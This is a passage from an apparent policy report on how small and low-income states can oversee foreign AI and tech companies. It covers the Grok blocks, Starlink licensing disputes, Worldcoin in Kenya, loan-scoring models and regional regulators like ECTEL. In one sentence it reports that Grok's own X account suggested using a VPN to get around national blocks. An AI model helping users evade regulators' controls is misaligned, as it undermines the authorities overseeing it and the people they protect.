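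| Legal basis | 2020 regulation on online services | Communications and Multimedia Act 1998 | Laws on cybercrime and child pornography |
| Dates in 2026 | 10 January to 1 February | 11 to 23 January | 16 to 21 January |
| What the company offered | Stronger safeguards, limits on some features, a plan for handling incidents | Confirmation that it had added the safeguards | Removal of image features that could produce deepfakes |

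Indonesia's regulation makes online services responsible for keeping prohibited content off their systems, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs issued order suspending Grok*. The ministry restored access to Grok after X Corp set out its plans in a letter. The ministry called this a basis for evaluation and said it could block Grok again, ANTARA reported.

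Malaysia is the closest parallel for the regulators discussed here. MCMC sent notices on 3 and 8 January demanding technical controls, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission issued temporary access restriction against Grok*. Shareef writes that X's replies relied mainly on users to report bad images, which MCMC judged insufficient, so it blocked Grok. Officials met X on 21 January. Two days later, MCMC lifted the block based on X's "initial confirmation", according to Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026).

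The Philippine telecom regulator blocked Grok because other bodies had decided it should. It did so within 24 hours of their request, according to Manila Bulletin's *CICC to lift access ban on Grok AI* (2026). The agencies made a joint technical assessment before they lifted the block, according to Newsbytes.PH's *DICT lifts ban on Grok after safeguards, compliance commitments*, so they did not rely only on the company's assurances.

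It is hard to tell how much the blocks achieved. X limited Grok's image tools to paying users on 9 January, the day before Indonesia acted. On 14 January xAI announced that X users could no longer use Grok to put real people in revealing clothing. Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked the chatbot by then, but Britain's communications regulator and California's attorney general had also opened investigations that week. The Philippines announced its block only hours after X's new measures, according to The Standard's *Philippines to ban Grok over deepfakes* (2026). Despite these measures, people were still using Grok to make sexual deepfakes in June 2026.

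The direct cost of a short block also depends on the size of the market. On the assumptions above, a chatbot company would lose about $13 million in profit if Indonesia blocked it for 22 days. It would lose about $24,000 if the small state did the same, which is less than it would pay its lawyers for a few days' work.

### South Sudan's five-day order

South Sudan, a low-income state, used the same tool against social media a year earlier. Its telecom regulator, the National Communications Authority, ordered internet providers on 22 January 2025 to block all social media for 30 to 90 days, according to the Internet Society. Videos that appeared to show the killing of South Sudanese people in Sudan had set off riots and revenge killings. Providers began blocking Facebook and TikTok, and the regulator lifted the order on 27 January.

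There are two explanations for the reversal. Bernama's *South Sudan Lifts Suspension of Facebook and TikTok* (2025) reports that the regulator wrote to providers that the platforms had removed the videos. If so, one of the world's poorest countries got a response from two of the world's largest technology companies within a week. But TRT Afrika's *South Sudan lifts ban on TikTok, Facebook after outcry* (2025) reported on 24 January that the government had given in to pressure from its own citizens and human rights groups. Removing particular videos is also a routine task for a social network, unlike changing how a chatbot answers everyone.

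### Licences and fines

A licence gives a regulator leverage when the company cannot operate without one. Starlink, a satellite internet company, needs permission to use radio frequencies, which Namibia refused in March 2026. The government gave no reason, but the official notice recorded that Starlink's local company had no Namibian owners, according to Space in Africa's *Namibia Denies Starlink Telecommunications Licence* (2026).

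The shutdown of Starlink in Uganda before the 2026 election was also about licensing, because the company had no licence. Starlink said that it had never sold its service in Uganda and that people had activated the equipment abroad and brought it in without approval. It later signed a licence, according to Space in Africa's *Uganda Grants Starlink an Operational Licence*. The company probably had good reason to give up a few unofficial customers for the chance to sell legally to the whole country.

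A chatbot company does not need radio frequencies, so a telecom regulator cannot put pressure on it by withholding a spectrum licence. The regulator could instead put conditions on a local partner. If a phone operator sells a data bundle with free use of a chatbot, the regulator could approve the bundle only if the chatbot's provider agrees to language tests. The company could still offer the chatbot without the operator, but it would lose the promotion and perhaps many new users.

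Fines are a weak threat by themselves. In July 2025 Uganda's Personal Data Protection Office, which is separate from the telecom regulator, found Google in breach of the data protection law. It ordered Google to register within 30 days, give the contact details of its data protection officer and document its legal basis for sending data abroad, according to DLA Piper (2025). New Vision's *Google declared in breach of Uganda's data protection laws* reports that the penalty for ignoring such an order is about 60,000 shillings a day. That is roughly $17 a day, or $6,100 a year, at 3,600 shillings to the dollar. The alternative penalty of up to six months in prison would matter more, but only to staff in Uganda, who may have no control over whether Google complies.

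Google appealed, then withdrew its appeal and agreed to comply, according to Today Africa. A promise to comply is weaker evidence than a completed registration, but if the report is right, the fine can hardly explain Google's decision. The three orders cost little to obey, and the regulator had no power to award compensation to the complainants. Google also had a tax presence in Uganda, which the regulator's head cited as evidence that the law applied to the company.

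A small state could copy the EU and set fines as a share of worldwide turnover, but it would have difficulty collecting them, because courts in one country generally refuse to enforce another's fines. A company with no office or bank account in the country could ignore the fine and lose nothing unless the state also threatened its local business.

### Payments, advertising and public contracts

A government could cut off a foreign AI company's local revenue without blocking its service. It could forbid banks and mobile-money companies to process subscriptions, or forbid local businesses to buy advertising from the company. Everyone who would have to obey these orders is inside the country.

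In the small-state example, a complete ban on payments and advertising would remove the company's $800,000 in revenue while it kept spending $400,000 to serve its users. The company would then have a reason to leave, and it would lose the same $400,000 in profit as under a block. Some customers would also get around the ban by paying with foreign cards. However, a government can apply the ban gradually, for example to new subscriptions first, and people can keep using the free service while the two sides negotiate. A telecom regulator would usually need the central bank to issue the order on payments.

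Public contracts may give a small state more leverage than its consumers do. If a government paid $20 a month for AI assistants for each of 5,000 civil servants, the contract would be worth $1.2 million a year, 1.5 times the company's consumer revenue in the example. Without any new law, the contract could require test results, notice of each new version of the model and access for an auditor. But it would protect only the people affected by the government's own system. The ministry that signs the contract would also have to be willing to cancel it.

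There appears to be no published case of a small or low-income state using either tool against an AI company.

### Kenya and Worldcoin

Kenya, a larger country included for comparison, took more than two years to get a foreign company to delete data it had collected unlawfully. Worldcoin, a project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, scans people's irises and gives them a digital identity and cryptocurrency. Crowds queued to register in Nairobi in 2023.

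In August 2023 Kenya's High Court ordered Worldcoin to stop processing new biometric data until it had heard a case brought by the data protection commissioner, according to JURIST's *Kenya High Court halts Worldcoin data processing amid privacy concerns* (2023). In September the commissioner found the companies behind the project liable for breaching privacy, partly because paying people in cryptocurrency had induced them to consent, according to CIPIT. Worldcoin also lost its registration that month, according to the Kenyan newspaper Nation.

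On 5 May 2025 Kenya's High Court ruled that Worldcoin had collected biometric data without a valid registration and had breached Kenyans' constitutional right to privacy. It ordered the project to delete the data and stop collecting more, according to Digital Policy Alert's *High Court in Nairobi ordered Worldcoin to delete biometric data*. Officials travelled to Germany in November 2025 to watch the deletion, Nation reports, and the commissioner confirmed that the data had been deleted, according to Techpoint Africa. The Katiba Institute, the Kenyan legal group that brought the case, commended the commissioner for ensuring full compliance.

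Kenyan authorities could stop Worldcoin's data collection on the spot because the company needed scanning devices, staff and willing people in Nairobi. A chatbot company can serve a country without having any of these there. Deletion was harder to check, because officials can watch a company erase the files it shows them but cannot be certain that no copy remains elsewhere. If a company had already trained a model on the data, deleting the files would not remove what the model had learned from them.

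### Starlink's licence in Lesotho

Foreign companies can also have powerful governments behind them. Starlink's licence in Lesotho came in the middle of tariff talks with the United States:

- In April 2024 Starlink applied for a licence.
- On 31 January 2025 Lesotho published new rules to accommodate satellite internet.
- On 20 March Lesotho's regulator, the LCA, finished a second round of consultation.
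- On 2 April President Trump announced a 50% tariff on goods from Lesotho, which he cut to 10% for 90 days a week later.
- On 7 April the US embassy reported that Lesotho's ministers wanted a signed agreement with Starlink by 15 April.
- On 14 April the LCA announced a ten-year licence.

The embassy's memo, which Mother Jones (2025) obtained, presents the licence as one way Lesotho's ministers tried to show commitment to the United States. The deputy prime minister and others described the deal as "essentially complete" a week before the regulator announced its board's decision. According to another State Department memo, reported by The Independent, Lesotho hoped the licence would show goodwill during the trade talks. ProPublica reports that embassy documents also record a multinational company's complaint that Starlink did not have to meet requirements that applied to its competitors.

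Lesotho's foreign minister, Lejone Mpotjoane, denied offering a faster licence in return for a trade deal and said the two "should not be conflated", according to New Era's *Lesotho grants licence to Musk's Starlink*. The LCA's *Licensing of the First Satellite Internet Service in Lesotho* (2025) describes a normal process, with two consultations and a report to its board. The White House told ProPublica that Musk had nothing to do with deals involving Starlink, and the State Department praised the service as a way to connect remote areas.

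The dates support part of each account. The LCA had changed its rules and finished consulting before the tariff, so Starlink might well have got its licence anyway. But the memos are good evidence that ministers saw the licence as useful in the talks, and that they told a foreign government about the outcome before the regulator told the public. Section Two, a civic organisation, opposed the licence because Starlink Lesotho is entirely foreign-owned. According to allAfrica's *Lesotho Gives in, Approves Starlink Licence*, the group said the LCA never consulted it after it objected.

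Any benefit to Lesotho was modest. In August the United States set a 15% tariff on Lesotho's goods (The Herald, 2025), while Kenya and Eswatini got 10% (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre). Lesotho sells the United States about $237 million of goods a year, so the five-point difference is worth about $11.9 million annually, more than the largest fine the LCA ever imposed on Vodacom.

The Gambia, a low-income state, held out for longer. Its regulator wanted an $85,000 licence fee from Starlink, and the US ambassador wrote that local officials "pressured" the regulator to drop the fee. In February 2025 the ambassador told the communications minister, Lamin Jabbi, that US aid projects were under review, including $25 million for the electricity system. Jabbi's deputy took this as a veiled threat, according to ProPublica, which got no reply from the ambassador or Starlink. Jabbi later confirmed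 to parliament that US officials had persistently urged him to speed up Starlink's licence, the Gambian newspaper The Standard reported.

Gambia's regulator had already recommended approval. Jabbi refused because Starlink had applied for the wrong type of permit, according to Space in Africa's *Gambia Delays Starlink Licence Amid National Security and Economic Concerns*. In this case, political control of licensing delayed a foreign company that the regulator alone would have let in sooner.

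These disputes concern internet access, but the same pressure could protect an AI company. SpaceX, which owns Starlink, has also owned xAI, the maker of Grok, since February 2026. A government that wanted to block Grok might therefore have to confront the company that connects its remote villages.

### What a block cannot reach

A virtual private network (VPN) sends a user's encrypted traffic through a server in another country. The local internet provider sees only a connection to that server, so it cannot tell that the user is talking to a blocked chatbot. Fortune (2026) reported that after the first Grok blocks, a post from the chatbot's own X account suggested using a VPN to get around them.

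VPNs weaken both the block and the regulator's bargaining position. If a quarter of users in the small state switched to VPNs, a block would cost the company $300,000 a year instead of $400,000, so it would gain nothing by paying $300,000 for language tests to avoid one. A regulator could try to block VPNs too, but banks and businesses use them for security.

Blocks are also imprecise. Grok was available inside X as well as in its own app. Internet providers can block a whole website or app, but they can't easily remove one feature, because encryption hides what each user is doing there. The regulator has to choose between blocking all of X and relying on the company to switch off the feature. Blocking all of X to stop one harmful tool can also silence a great deal of ordinary speech, a danger already seen in Uganda's election shutdown.

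A block may miss a chatbot built into another company's product. If a shopping app sends customers' questions to its own server abroad, and that server passes them to the blocked chatbot, the local internet provider sees only traffic to the shopping app's server.

Regulators have even less control over models that anyone can download. Once a copy is on a laptop, it works without an internet connection, and people can pass it on with a memory stick. Its developer may not know who has it and cannot switch it off. Blocking the download site would slow new users but would not affect existing copies.

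A downloaded model that scores loans still has a deployer. If the mobile-money subsidiary stopped using the foreign company's servers and ran a free model on its own computers, the regulator would have no foreign provider to deal with. The records, staff and computers would all be in the country. The regulator would need authority over the lender, but in many countries the central bank holds that authority.

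## Would another national body do the job better?

A central bank that licenses lenders would usually oversee the loan model better than the telecom regulator. It already has staff who understand credit and authority over the company, although it may focus more on whether borrowers repay than on whom the lender turns away. The telecom regulator remains the best choice for an operator's own systems. None of the existing regulators knows much about hospitals or welfare offices, and a new AI commission would start with no staff or experience.

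The table compares typical bodies, and individual countries differ. In some, including Malawi and Eswatini, the telecom regulator is also the data protection authority.

| Body | Authority over | Staff | Independence | Knows best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom regulator | Licensed operators | Radio engineers, lawyers | Often weak against ministers; depends on operators' fees | Networks |
| Data protection authority | Almost anyone using personal data, including ministries | Few, mostly lawyers | Often part of another public body | Use of data |
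| Central bank | Banks and the lenders it licenses | Economists, bank examiners | Has its own income | Credit |
| Competition or consumer agency | Most businesses | Lawyers, investigators | Varies widely | Sales practices |
| New AI commission | Whatever the new law covers | None at first | Depends on the law | Nothing at first |

### The telecom regulators' case, and the case against

Telecom regulators base their claim to oversee AI on convergence, the merging of networks, content and services into one business. In the 2025 guidelines published by the Digital Regulation Platform, they also asked for the means to analyse consumer data and address technology's unequal effects on different groups. Comparing loan approvals for men and women is an example of such analysis.

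The guidelines contain no argument that a telecom regulator would do the job better than a central bank. They recommend joint task forces, shared laboratories and working groups with other public bodies. According to ITU, the 2026 guidelines, which regulators endorsed in Ankara on 15 May, also call for stronger coordination between sectors. The regulators' documents therefore support sharing the work with other bodies more clearly than they support giving telecom regulators sole responsibility.

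The practical case for using the telecom regulator is stronger. It already has an office, lawyers, some income and a register of licensees. Operators answer its letters because they need their licences. A new body would take years to build all of this.

One objection to using telecom regulators is that some have a history of censorship. Ugandans who lost internet access before the 2026 election on UCC's orders have reason to worry about giving the same body their payment records. Another objection is that regulators depend on operators for income. If an operator's fees also apply to mobile money, as Lesotho's regulator wanted, an order to stop lending would slightly reduce the regulator's income.

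The third objection is that telecom staff know little about health or welfare. Suppose a hospital uses a model that misses 8% of tuberculosis cases on chest X-rays. A telecom engineer could check that figure, but deciding whether it is acceptable requires knowing how many cases local doctors miss and how quickly a second test would catch the cases the model missed. The health ministry has people who know this, but it may have a conflict of interest if it bought the model.

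### Data protection authorities

A data protection authority can investigate the lender, the software company and a ministry under one law. In Kenya, a larger country included for comparison, the data protection commissioner acted against Worldcoin and, in September 2023, fined the digital lender Mulla Pride 2.98 million shillings (about $20,000). The lender had obtained people's contact details from third parties and used them to send threatening messages. Both cases concerned how a company got and used data, and the commissioner did not have to test a model.

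European authorities have handled cases closer to the loan problem. In 2025 Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 for not properly explaining automated refusals to credit card applicants with good credit records. In a 2023 case about the German scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's highest court ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. Malawi's law has a similar rule on automated decisions, so MACRA could use the same reasoning against the foreign company whose score determines who gets a loan. Both European cases helped people find out why they were refused, but neither settled whether a scoring model treated women fairly.

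Kenya's commissioner has also drafted guidance on how AI systems can comply with data protection law. CIPESA, a digital rights organisation, welcomed the draft but listed gaps in it, as Kambua reports in *CIPESA Weighs in on Kenya's Draft Guidance Notes on AI*.

Independence is a problem where a data protection authority is part of another public body. Uganda's data protection office, for example, is part of the government's IT agency, which runs some of the systems the office might have to investigate.

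### The central bank

Kenya's central bank began licensing digital lenders in 2022, after public complaints about high charges, abusive debt collection and misuse of personal data. In June 2025 it announced that it had licensed 126 of more than 700 applicants since March 2022, about three a month. Many of the others had not submitted all their documents. Checking a company's owners and paperwork is easier than auditing its model, so the backlog suggests that audits would need extra staff. Still, licensing lets the central bank know which lenders exist and require them to keep records.

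Financial supervisors can often get results without a new law. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines five documents on AI in finance. None creates a statutory duty, but the study classes 15 of their 21 provisions as enforceable. It attributes this to the relationship between supervisor and firm, since a bank that ignores guidance can expect questions at the next inspection. A telecom regulator would have the same kind of influence over its operators, but not over a separate lender.

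The central bank's weakness is that it mainly aims to keep lenders solvent, and a model that rejects reliable borrowers does not threaten that. In the earlier example, the subsidiary made 5,200 loans and 440 borrowers did not repay, a default rate of 8.5%. If it also lent to 400 of the women it had refused, and 90% of them repaid, the rate would rise to 8.6%. Lending more fairly would make the subsidiary look slightly worse on a figure that bank supervisors follow closely. A central bank would need an explicit duty to protect consumers before it could be expected to look for this problem.

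Some central banks want a role in AI. The governor of the Bank of Mozambique, in a low-income state, has called for rules on AI in the financial system (Whitehead, *Bank of Mozambique Governor Calls for Regulation of AI*, 2026). But Kiribati and Tuvalu, both small states, have no central bank and use the Australian dollar.

### Competition and consumer agencies

Competition and consumer protection agencies can act against most businesses, licensed or not, and can sometimes impose much larger fines than a data protection authority can. Nigeria's competition and consumer commission fined Meta, the owner of Facebook and WhatsApp, $220 million in July 2024 over its handling of users' data, and a tribunal upheld the fine in April 2025. Meta had far more business at stake in Nigeria than it would in a small state.

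An agency may also change companies' behaviour without fining them. An expert told Schwab and colleagues that Chile's consumer agency had recommended more openness about AI. Companies resisted at first, the expert said, but chatbots on Chilean commercial websites now identify themselves as AI. This is one person's account, and other pressures may have contributed.

Consumer law fits the loan model less well. It deals mainly with misleading claims, unfair terms and poor service, and a lender that refuses someone without giving a reason may have done none of these. Competition law would matter mainly if an operator kept its phone records from rival lenders. Many small states also have no consumer or competition agency, or have one with only a few staff.

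### A new AI commission

Few governments have created a dedicated AI regulator. Schwab and colleagues counted 144 bodies that govern general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions, and only nine were dedicated AI regulators. Almost four in five of the 144 existed before they began working on AI. Of these, 84 had since gained a formal AI mandate, and 29 dealt with AI without one.

The older bodies were also more likely to have enforcement powers. Only four of the 31 bodies created specifically for AI had them, and one of those, Kenya's proposed commissioner, exists only in a bill. Across all 144 bodies, 48% had enforcement powers, so more than half of the older ones must have had them.

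The study shows what governments chose, but it did not measure how well the bodies performed. None of the twenty jurisdictions is a low-income or small state. Ministries were the largest group, with 53 bodies, so using an older body often meant giving the work to a minister's own staff.

Cost may explain some of the choice. A separate commission would need staff that an existing regulator already has. If it added a commissioner on $70,000, an accountant on $30,000 and an administrator on $15,000 to the three-person AI unit, the yearly bill, including employer costs, would rise from $233,000 to about $383,000 on the earlier salary assumptions. At 11 audits a year, each audit would cost about $35,000 instead of $21,000. The commission's yearly bill would be about half the invented small-state telecom regulator's total income of $768,000.

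#### Kenya's bill

Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill, sponsored by Senator Karen Nyamu, would create such a commissioner. The Senate published it on 19 February 2026 and gave it a first reading on 2 April, according to the Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest, The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026). According to the accounting firm EY (2026), the bill justifies the new office on the grounds that existing laws leave gaps.

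The president would nominate the commissioner, and parliament would confirm the choice. The commissioner could compel testimony, see records and inspect AI systems in companies and government, according to ITWeb Africa's *Kenya moves to create AI watchdog*. These powers go further than MACRA's. The commissioner could also issue enforcement notices, and offenders would face a fine of 5 million shillings, according to allAfrica's *Kenya*. A fine of that size, about $39,000, would not deter a large foreign company.

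It is unclear how the bill would treat the loan model. According to a commentary by the law firm Oraro, the bill defines a high-risk system as one that poses significant risks to health, safety, rights or welfare "as prescribed by regulations". Loan scoring could therefore count as high-risk only once those regulations existed. Malawi has been waiting for regulations under its data protection law since 2024.

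In October a Senate committee rejected the bill over concerns that harsh penalties and compliance rules could stifle local innovation, as Ngugi reported in *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board* (2026). The committee wants a national policy before any AI law, according to Whitehead (2026), in *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*. The delay could give Kenya time to decide how a commissioner would work with its data protection authority and central bank. Until then, both have to rely on their existing powers.

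#### South Africa's seven new bodies

South Africa, another larger country included for comparison, was more ambitious. Its draft AI policy of April 2026 proposed seven new institutions, which TechCentral listed:

- a national AI commission or office, to coordinate policy
- an ethics board, to deal with bias, privacy and fairness
- a regulatory authority, to carry out audits and issue certificates
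- an ombudsperson, to hear challenges to AI decisions
- a safety institute
- a monitoring centre
- an insurance fund, for people harmed by AI when it is hard to establish who is liable

The draft would also have widened the role of the telecom regulator, Icasa, to cover the ethical use of AI in telecoms, IT and broadcasting. A forum would have brought Icasa together with the data protection, competition and financial regulators and the central bank. The law firm Bowmans notes that the draft gave the Human Rights Commission a role too.

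Under the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026), a woman refused a loan by an AI model might have had to choose between the ombudsperson, the ethics board, the new regulatory authority, the data protection regulator and the financial conduct regulator. The draft did not estimate the cost of any of the new bodies, and it left designing them and securing their funding until the second year.

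The minister withdrew the draft on 26 April, 16 days after publication, because its reference list contained fictitious sources (SAnews, *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy*, 2026). The government then planned to issue guidelines and leave each sector to write its own AI strategy (van Rooyen, *Radical rethink for South Africa's national AI policy*, 2026). The new version is due to reach the cabinet by March 2027, and the public can comment only after that (van Rooyen, *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*, 2026).

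In November, officials told parliament's communications committee that they had no mandate to brief it on the new draft AI policy, according to *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft* (Whitehead, 2026). The committee's members are considering a separate AI law.

South African lawyers disagree about how much new law the country needs. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) wants the government to use existing laws where possible, to avoid duplicate rules. Nokuthula Olorunju, whose doctoral thesis at the University of Cape Town was on AI bias and the constitution, argues for a binding framework without further delay, according to ITWeb's *UCT research warns SA cannot delay AI regulation* (2026). A country could do both by writing binding rules on automated decisions and letting existing regulators enforce them.

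### Vodacom's case for lighter rules

In October 2026 Vodacom and Bowmans published a joint paper on how African countries should govern AI. According to Gibson (2026), in *AI governance in Africa must reflect the continent's realities*, they want regulation to develop in phases as institutions gain capacity, and they want countries to agree on common principles, terms and risk categories. They also support human oversight, transparency and fairness. Van Rooyen (2026), in *Vodacom pitches a lighter AI rulebook as Pretoria redraws its policy*, describes the proposal as lighter than the EU's rules.

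Vodacom is one of the companies these rules would regulate. It operates directly in six countries and through affiliates in two more, according to Mobile Europe. Its subsidiary in Lesotho is already helping to review the country's Communications Act.

There is a case for waiting until a regulator can enforce AI rules. Rules that nobody can enforce burden only honest companies, and Europe postponed its high-risk duties partly because its authorities were not ready. But governments rarely pay for auditors until a law gives them something to audit. Lithuania gave its telecom regulator the job first and then studied which skills were missing. A low-income state could start with simple duties, such as requiring lenders to tell the regulator when they use a scoring model and to keep loan files, and add audits once it has people to do them.

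### Who should oversee the loan model

Where the central bank licenses the lender, it should lead. In Malawi the governor of the central bank is also the registrar of financial institutions, so the loan subsidiary would have a supervisor besides MACRA. The work could be divided like this:

1. The central bank asks every licensed lender whether it uses a scoring model, and requires each one to keep a complete loan file.
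2. The data protection authority checks whether the lender may use the data and whether it explains refusals.
3. The telecom regulator checks how the phone operator shares call and airtime records, and whether rival lenders can get them on the same terms.
4. One data scientist tests the file for all three, and the central bank issues any order about lending.

The law would have to let the three bodies share the file, or a lender could cite banking secrecy to keep it from two of them. It would also have to name the central bank as the lead and give it a deadline to act, or each body could wait for the others.

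Existing reporting duties alone would not reveal the problem. Schwab and colleagues point out that an AI failure may trigger no report if it causes no data breach, service outage or suspicious transaction. A model that unfairly refuses women loans causes none of these, so the lender would need a specific duty to report approval rates.

The best lead body depends on the AI system. The telecom regulator should continue to oversee an operator's fraud detector and customer chatbot. The data protection authority is the natural choice for police cameras, but only if ministers cannot easily remove its head. To oversee a model used to select who gets cash aid, the authority would need help from people who understand poverty surveys.

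Ireland, a richer country included for comparison, is taking a similar approach. Its 2026 AI bill would create an AI office alongside existing authorities and amend the laws on the central bank, communications, and competition and consumer protection, according to the Irish parliament (Oireachtas, 2026). This approach works only in a country with several capable regulators to coordinate. In a small state without a central bank, the choice may be between the finance ministry and the telecom regulator, and a ministry that owns shares in the phone company would be a poor judge of that company's loans.

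## Can regional bodies, foreign approvals or funders fill the gap?

Regional bodies, foreign approvals and development funders can each supply part of an AI audit, but a national authority still has to order the company to change its system. The oldest regional telecom regulator could spread the cost of specialists across five small states, yet its members have spent about 17 years trying to pass one common communications law. Foreign approvals are cheap to use but reveal little about local languages and customers. Funders have money and can set conditions, but these would not apply to most private lenders.

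### How five small states share a regulator

Five small states in the eastern Caribbean, with about half a million people between them, share a telecom regulator. Saint Lucia, Grenada, Dominica, St Vincent and the Grenadines, and St Kitts and Nevis signed a treaty in 2000 creating the Eastern Caribbean Telecommunications Authority (ECTEL). It was the first regional telecom regulator in the world, according to the World Bank's *Telecommunications reform in the OECS* (2006).

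ECTEL's own director of economics and finance, Hector Fontenelle (2024), in *The EC Bill*, described it more modestly, as an advisory body to the five national regulators. The Saint Lucia Attorney General's Chambers' *Treaty Establishing the Eastern Caribbean Telecommunications Authority* (2023) divides the work as follows:

| Body | Members | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Ministers | The five communications ministers | Sets ECTEL's budget, fees and policy by majority vote |
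| Board | One person from each state, whom the minister appoints for a year | Advises the Council and the states |
| Directorate | A managing director and staff | Reviews licence applications, manages radio spectrum, drafts common rules |
| National commission | One in each state | Supervises operators from day to day |
| National government | | Passes the laws and acts on ECTEL's advice about licences |

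If ECTEL finds an operator breaching its licence, it can recommend that the state suspend or revoke the licence. The state then decides whether to act.

A single minister has less power over ECTEL than over a national regulator. The managing director serves a three-year term, and only the Council can end it early, on the Board's advice and for listed reasons. One of these reasons, failing to perform effectively, is broad, but a minister who wanted to do what Lesotho's minister did to the chair of that country's regulator would still need colleagues from other countries to agree. Board members are more exposed because each depends on one minister for reappointment every year.

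ECTEL's revenue includes royalties from managing the radio spectrum. Its five member states have to cover any shortfall, and ECTEL returns any surplus to them. It therefore can't easily save up for an AI unit, and the ministers would have to put one in the budget.

The cost per state would be fairly low. On the earlier assumptions, a three-person unit costs $233,000 a year. Split equally among five states, that is $46,600 each, or 6% of the invented small-state regulator's income instead of the 30% it would pay alone. The unit could complete about 11 audits a year, roughly two for each state. One audit might also serve several states, since the same companies often operate across the region.

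Pooling would not remove national overheads, because each state would still need someone to handle complaints and sign orders. St Vincent's commission, the NTRC, has its own five commissioners, director, spectrum manager and accountant, according to its *Annual Report 2025*.

A joint threat to block a foreign company would also be stronger. In the earlier example, a chatbot company would lose $400,000 a year in profit if a state of 500,000 people blocked it, so it made sense for the company to pay $300,000 for language tests. An ECTEL state of 100,000 people could cost the company only $80,000 a year. All five members together could cost it $400,000, but if two stayed out, the loss would fall to $240,000 and the company would do better to refuse the tests. ECTEL cannot order a block itself, so each national authority would have to decide separately whether to take part.

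### What ECTEL has achieved

James Fletcher, a former chairman of ECTEL's Council, recalled in a lecture that before ECTEL, Cable & Wireless had exclusive licences in the region and customers had nowhere to complain (Searchlight, *ECTEL marks 22nd anniversary with lecture on E-communications bill*, 2022). ECTEL (2025) lists a steep fall in prices and the 2019 introduction of number portability among its milestones.

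Number portability is the more convincing achievement, because it required operators to cooperate in all five states, and Faccio and Zingales linked it to lower prices elsewhere. Price changes are harder to credit to ECTEL. Between 2020 and late 2024, the price of a gigabyte on the cheapest monthly prepaid package fell from $9.25 to $1.42 in Dominica but rose from $2.50 to $2.90 in Grenada, according to the World Bank's *Caribbean Digital Transformation Project* (2025). Grenada's price had been $0.97 four months before the late 2024 reading, so these figures may reflect one company's latest offer as much as regulation.

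The national commissions also process licences and type approvals on a shared online platform (Searchlight, 2022). A shared register of AI systems could work similarly.

ECTEL's rules on service quality have a worse record. It adopted them in 2007 after two rounds of consultation, and four of the five states had put them into national law by 2009. St Vincent had not done so by 2015. When ECTEL asked the national regulators that year how the rules were working, those in Dominica and Grenada were not receiving the operators' measurements or enforcing the rules, according to the Digital Regulation Platform's *The ECTEL experience of quality of service regulation* (2020). The law allowed a fine of about $1,850 or six months in prison for withholding information, but the regulators did not appear to use these penalties. Common rules and shared experts had not helped with the simplest step of asking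 operators for their figures.

### Seventeen years for one communications law

ECTEL's treaty allows it to draft laws but leaves the five parliaments to pass them. The Electronic Communications Bill, which replaces national telecom laws from around 2000, has moved slowly:

- In 2009, work on the bill began, going by Fletcher's complaint in 2022 that it had taken 13 years.
- In February 2014, ECTEL reviewed a draft with the states' legal drafters, according to ECTEL (2016).
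- In July 2018, the prime ministers of Saint Lucia and Grenada signed a change to the treaty that had to come before the bill, The Voice (2018) reported.
- In February 2021, St Kitts and Nevis became the first state to pass the bill.
- In October 2022, St Vincent became the second, according to the Government of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines (2022).
- In February 2026, ministers were still reviewing its progress, according to Caribbean Times' *Eastern Caribbean Telecommunications Authority to host 49th council meeting*.

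The new law gives customers more protection, including a tribunal for unresolved disputes with operators. The Voice (2024) reported that Hector Fontenelle said she did not think the old act contained the word "consumer". But the changes deal with communications companies, and the treaty's definition of electronic communications excludes content services, so overseeing a loan model or a chatbot would need a separate law.

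ECTEL's ministers are interested in AI. In February 2026 Konris Maynard, chairman of its Council of Ministers, said ECTEL was "critically placed" to protect consumers as AI advances, according to Nevis Pages' *Council of Ministers Reaffirms ECTEL’s Role in Safeguarding Consumers Amid Emerging Technologies* (2026). The treaty lets the Council give ECTEL further functions by resolution, which normally needs only a majority. Three of the five ministers could therefore probably ask ECTEL to start testing AI systems within a few months, as long as the work related to communications. Changing the treaty itself would require all five states to agree.

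The five states already share a body better suited to overseeing the loan model, the Eastern Caribbean Central Bank, which also serves three other governments. By July 2024 the bank had adopted a regional payments law that would let it regulate payment companies, according to the World Bank. As with ECTEL, the national part lagged behind the regional one. None of the four states in the World Bank's project, which leaves out St Kitts and Nevis, had yet adopted the matching national rules on licensing digital financial services.

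Some officials want pooling on a larger scale. The Caribbean AI Task Force's *Interim Report* (2025) proposed a regional AI oversight network that would set certification standards and keep a registry of approved systems. It also proposed a shared compliance and enforcement unit to help smaller states with technical monitoring. The Task Force, which a conference of Caribbean telecom ministers set up, launched its final report in July 2026, according to the University of the West Indies (2026). Governments would still have to create the unit, pay for it and give its findings legal effect.

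### A lighter arrangement in the Pacific

Pacific states tried pooling advice without creating a regional regulator. The Pacific ICT Regulatory Resource Centre opened in 2010 at the University of the South Pacific in Fiji, with World Bank funding. It offered national regulators expert advice and training but left every decision to them.

A centre like this can begin work much sooner than ECTEL could, because it needs no treaty or new law. But its funding is less secure. ECTEL has been funded by spectrum royalties for 26 years, while a resource centre that starts on a grant has to persuade its members to pay when the grant ends. Regulators as small as the invented one would each have to give up other work to pay.

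Shared AI tests would also be less useful in the Pacific than in the Caribbean. People in both Saint Lucia and Dominica speak English and a French-based Creole, so one set of chatbot questions could serve both countries. Samoa, Tonga, Kiribati and Vanuatu would each need questions in a different language, but they could still share a data scientist, a test method and a contract requiring providers to cooperate.

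### What African bodies can do

The African Union, whose 55 member states include all 21 low-income states in Africa, adopted a Continental AI Strategy in July 2024. The Caribbean AI Task Force lists the strategy as a voluntary guide. Of the ten regional and international AI instruments on its list, only the EU's AI Act and a Council of Europe treaty are binding.

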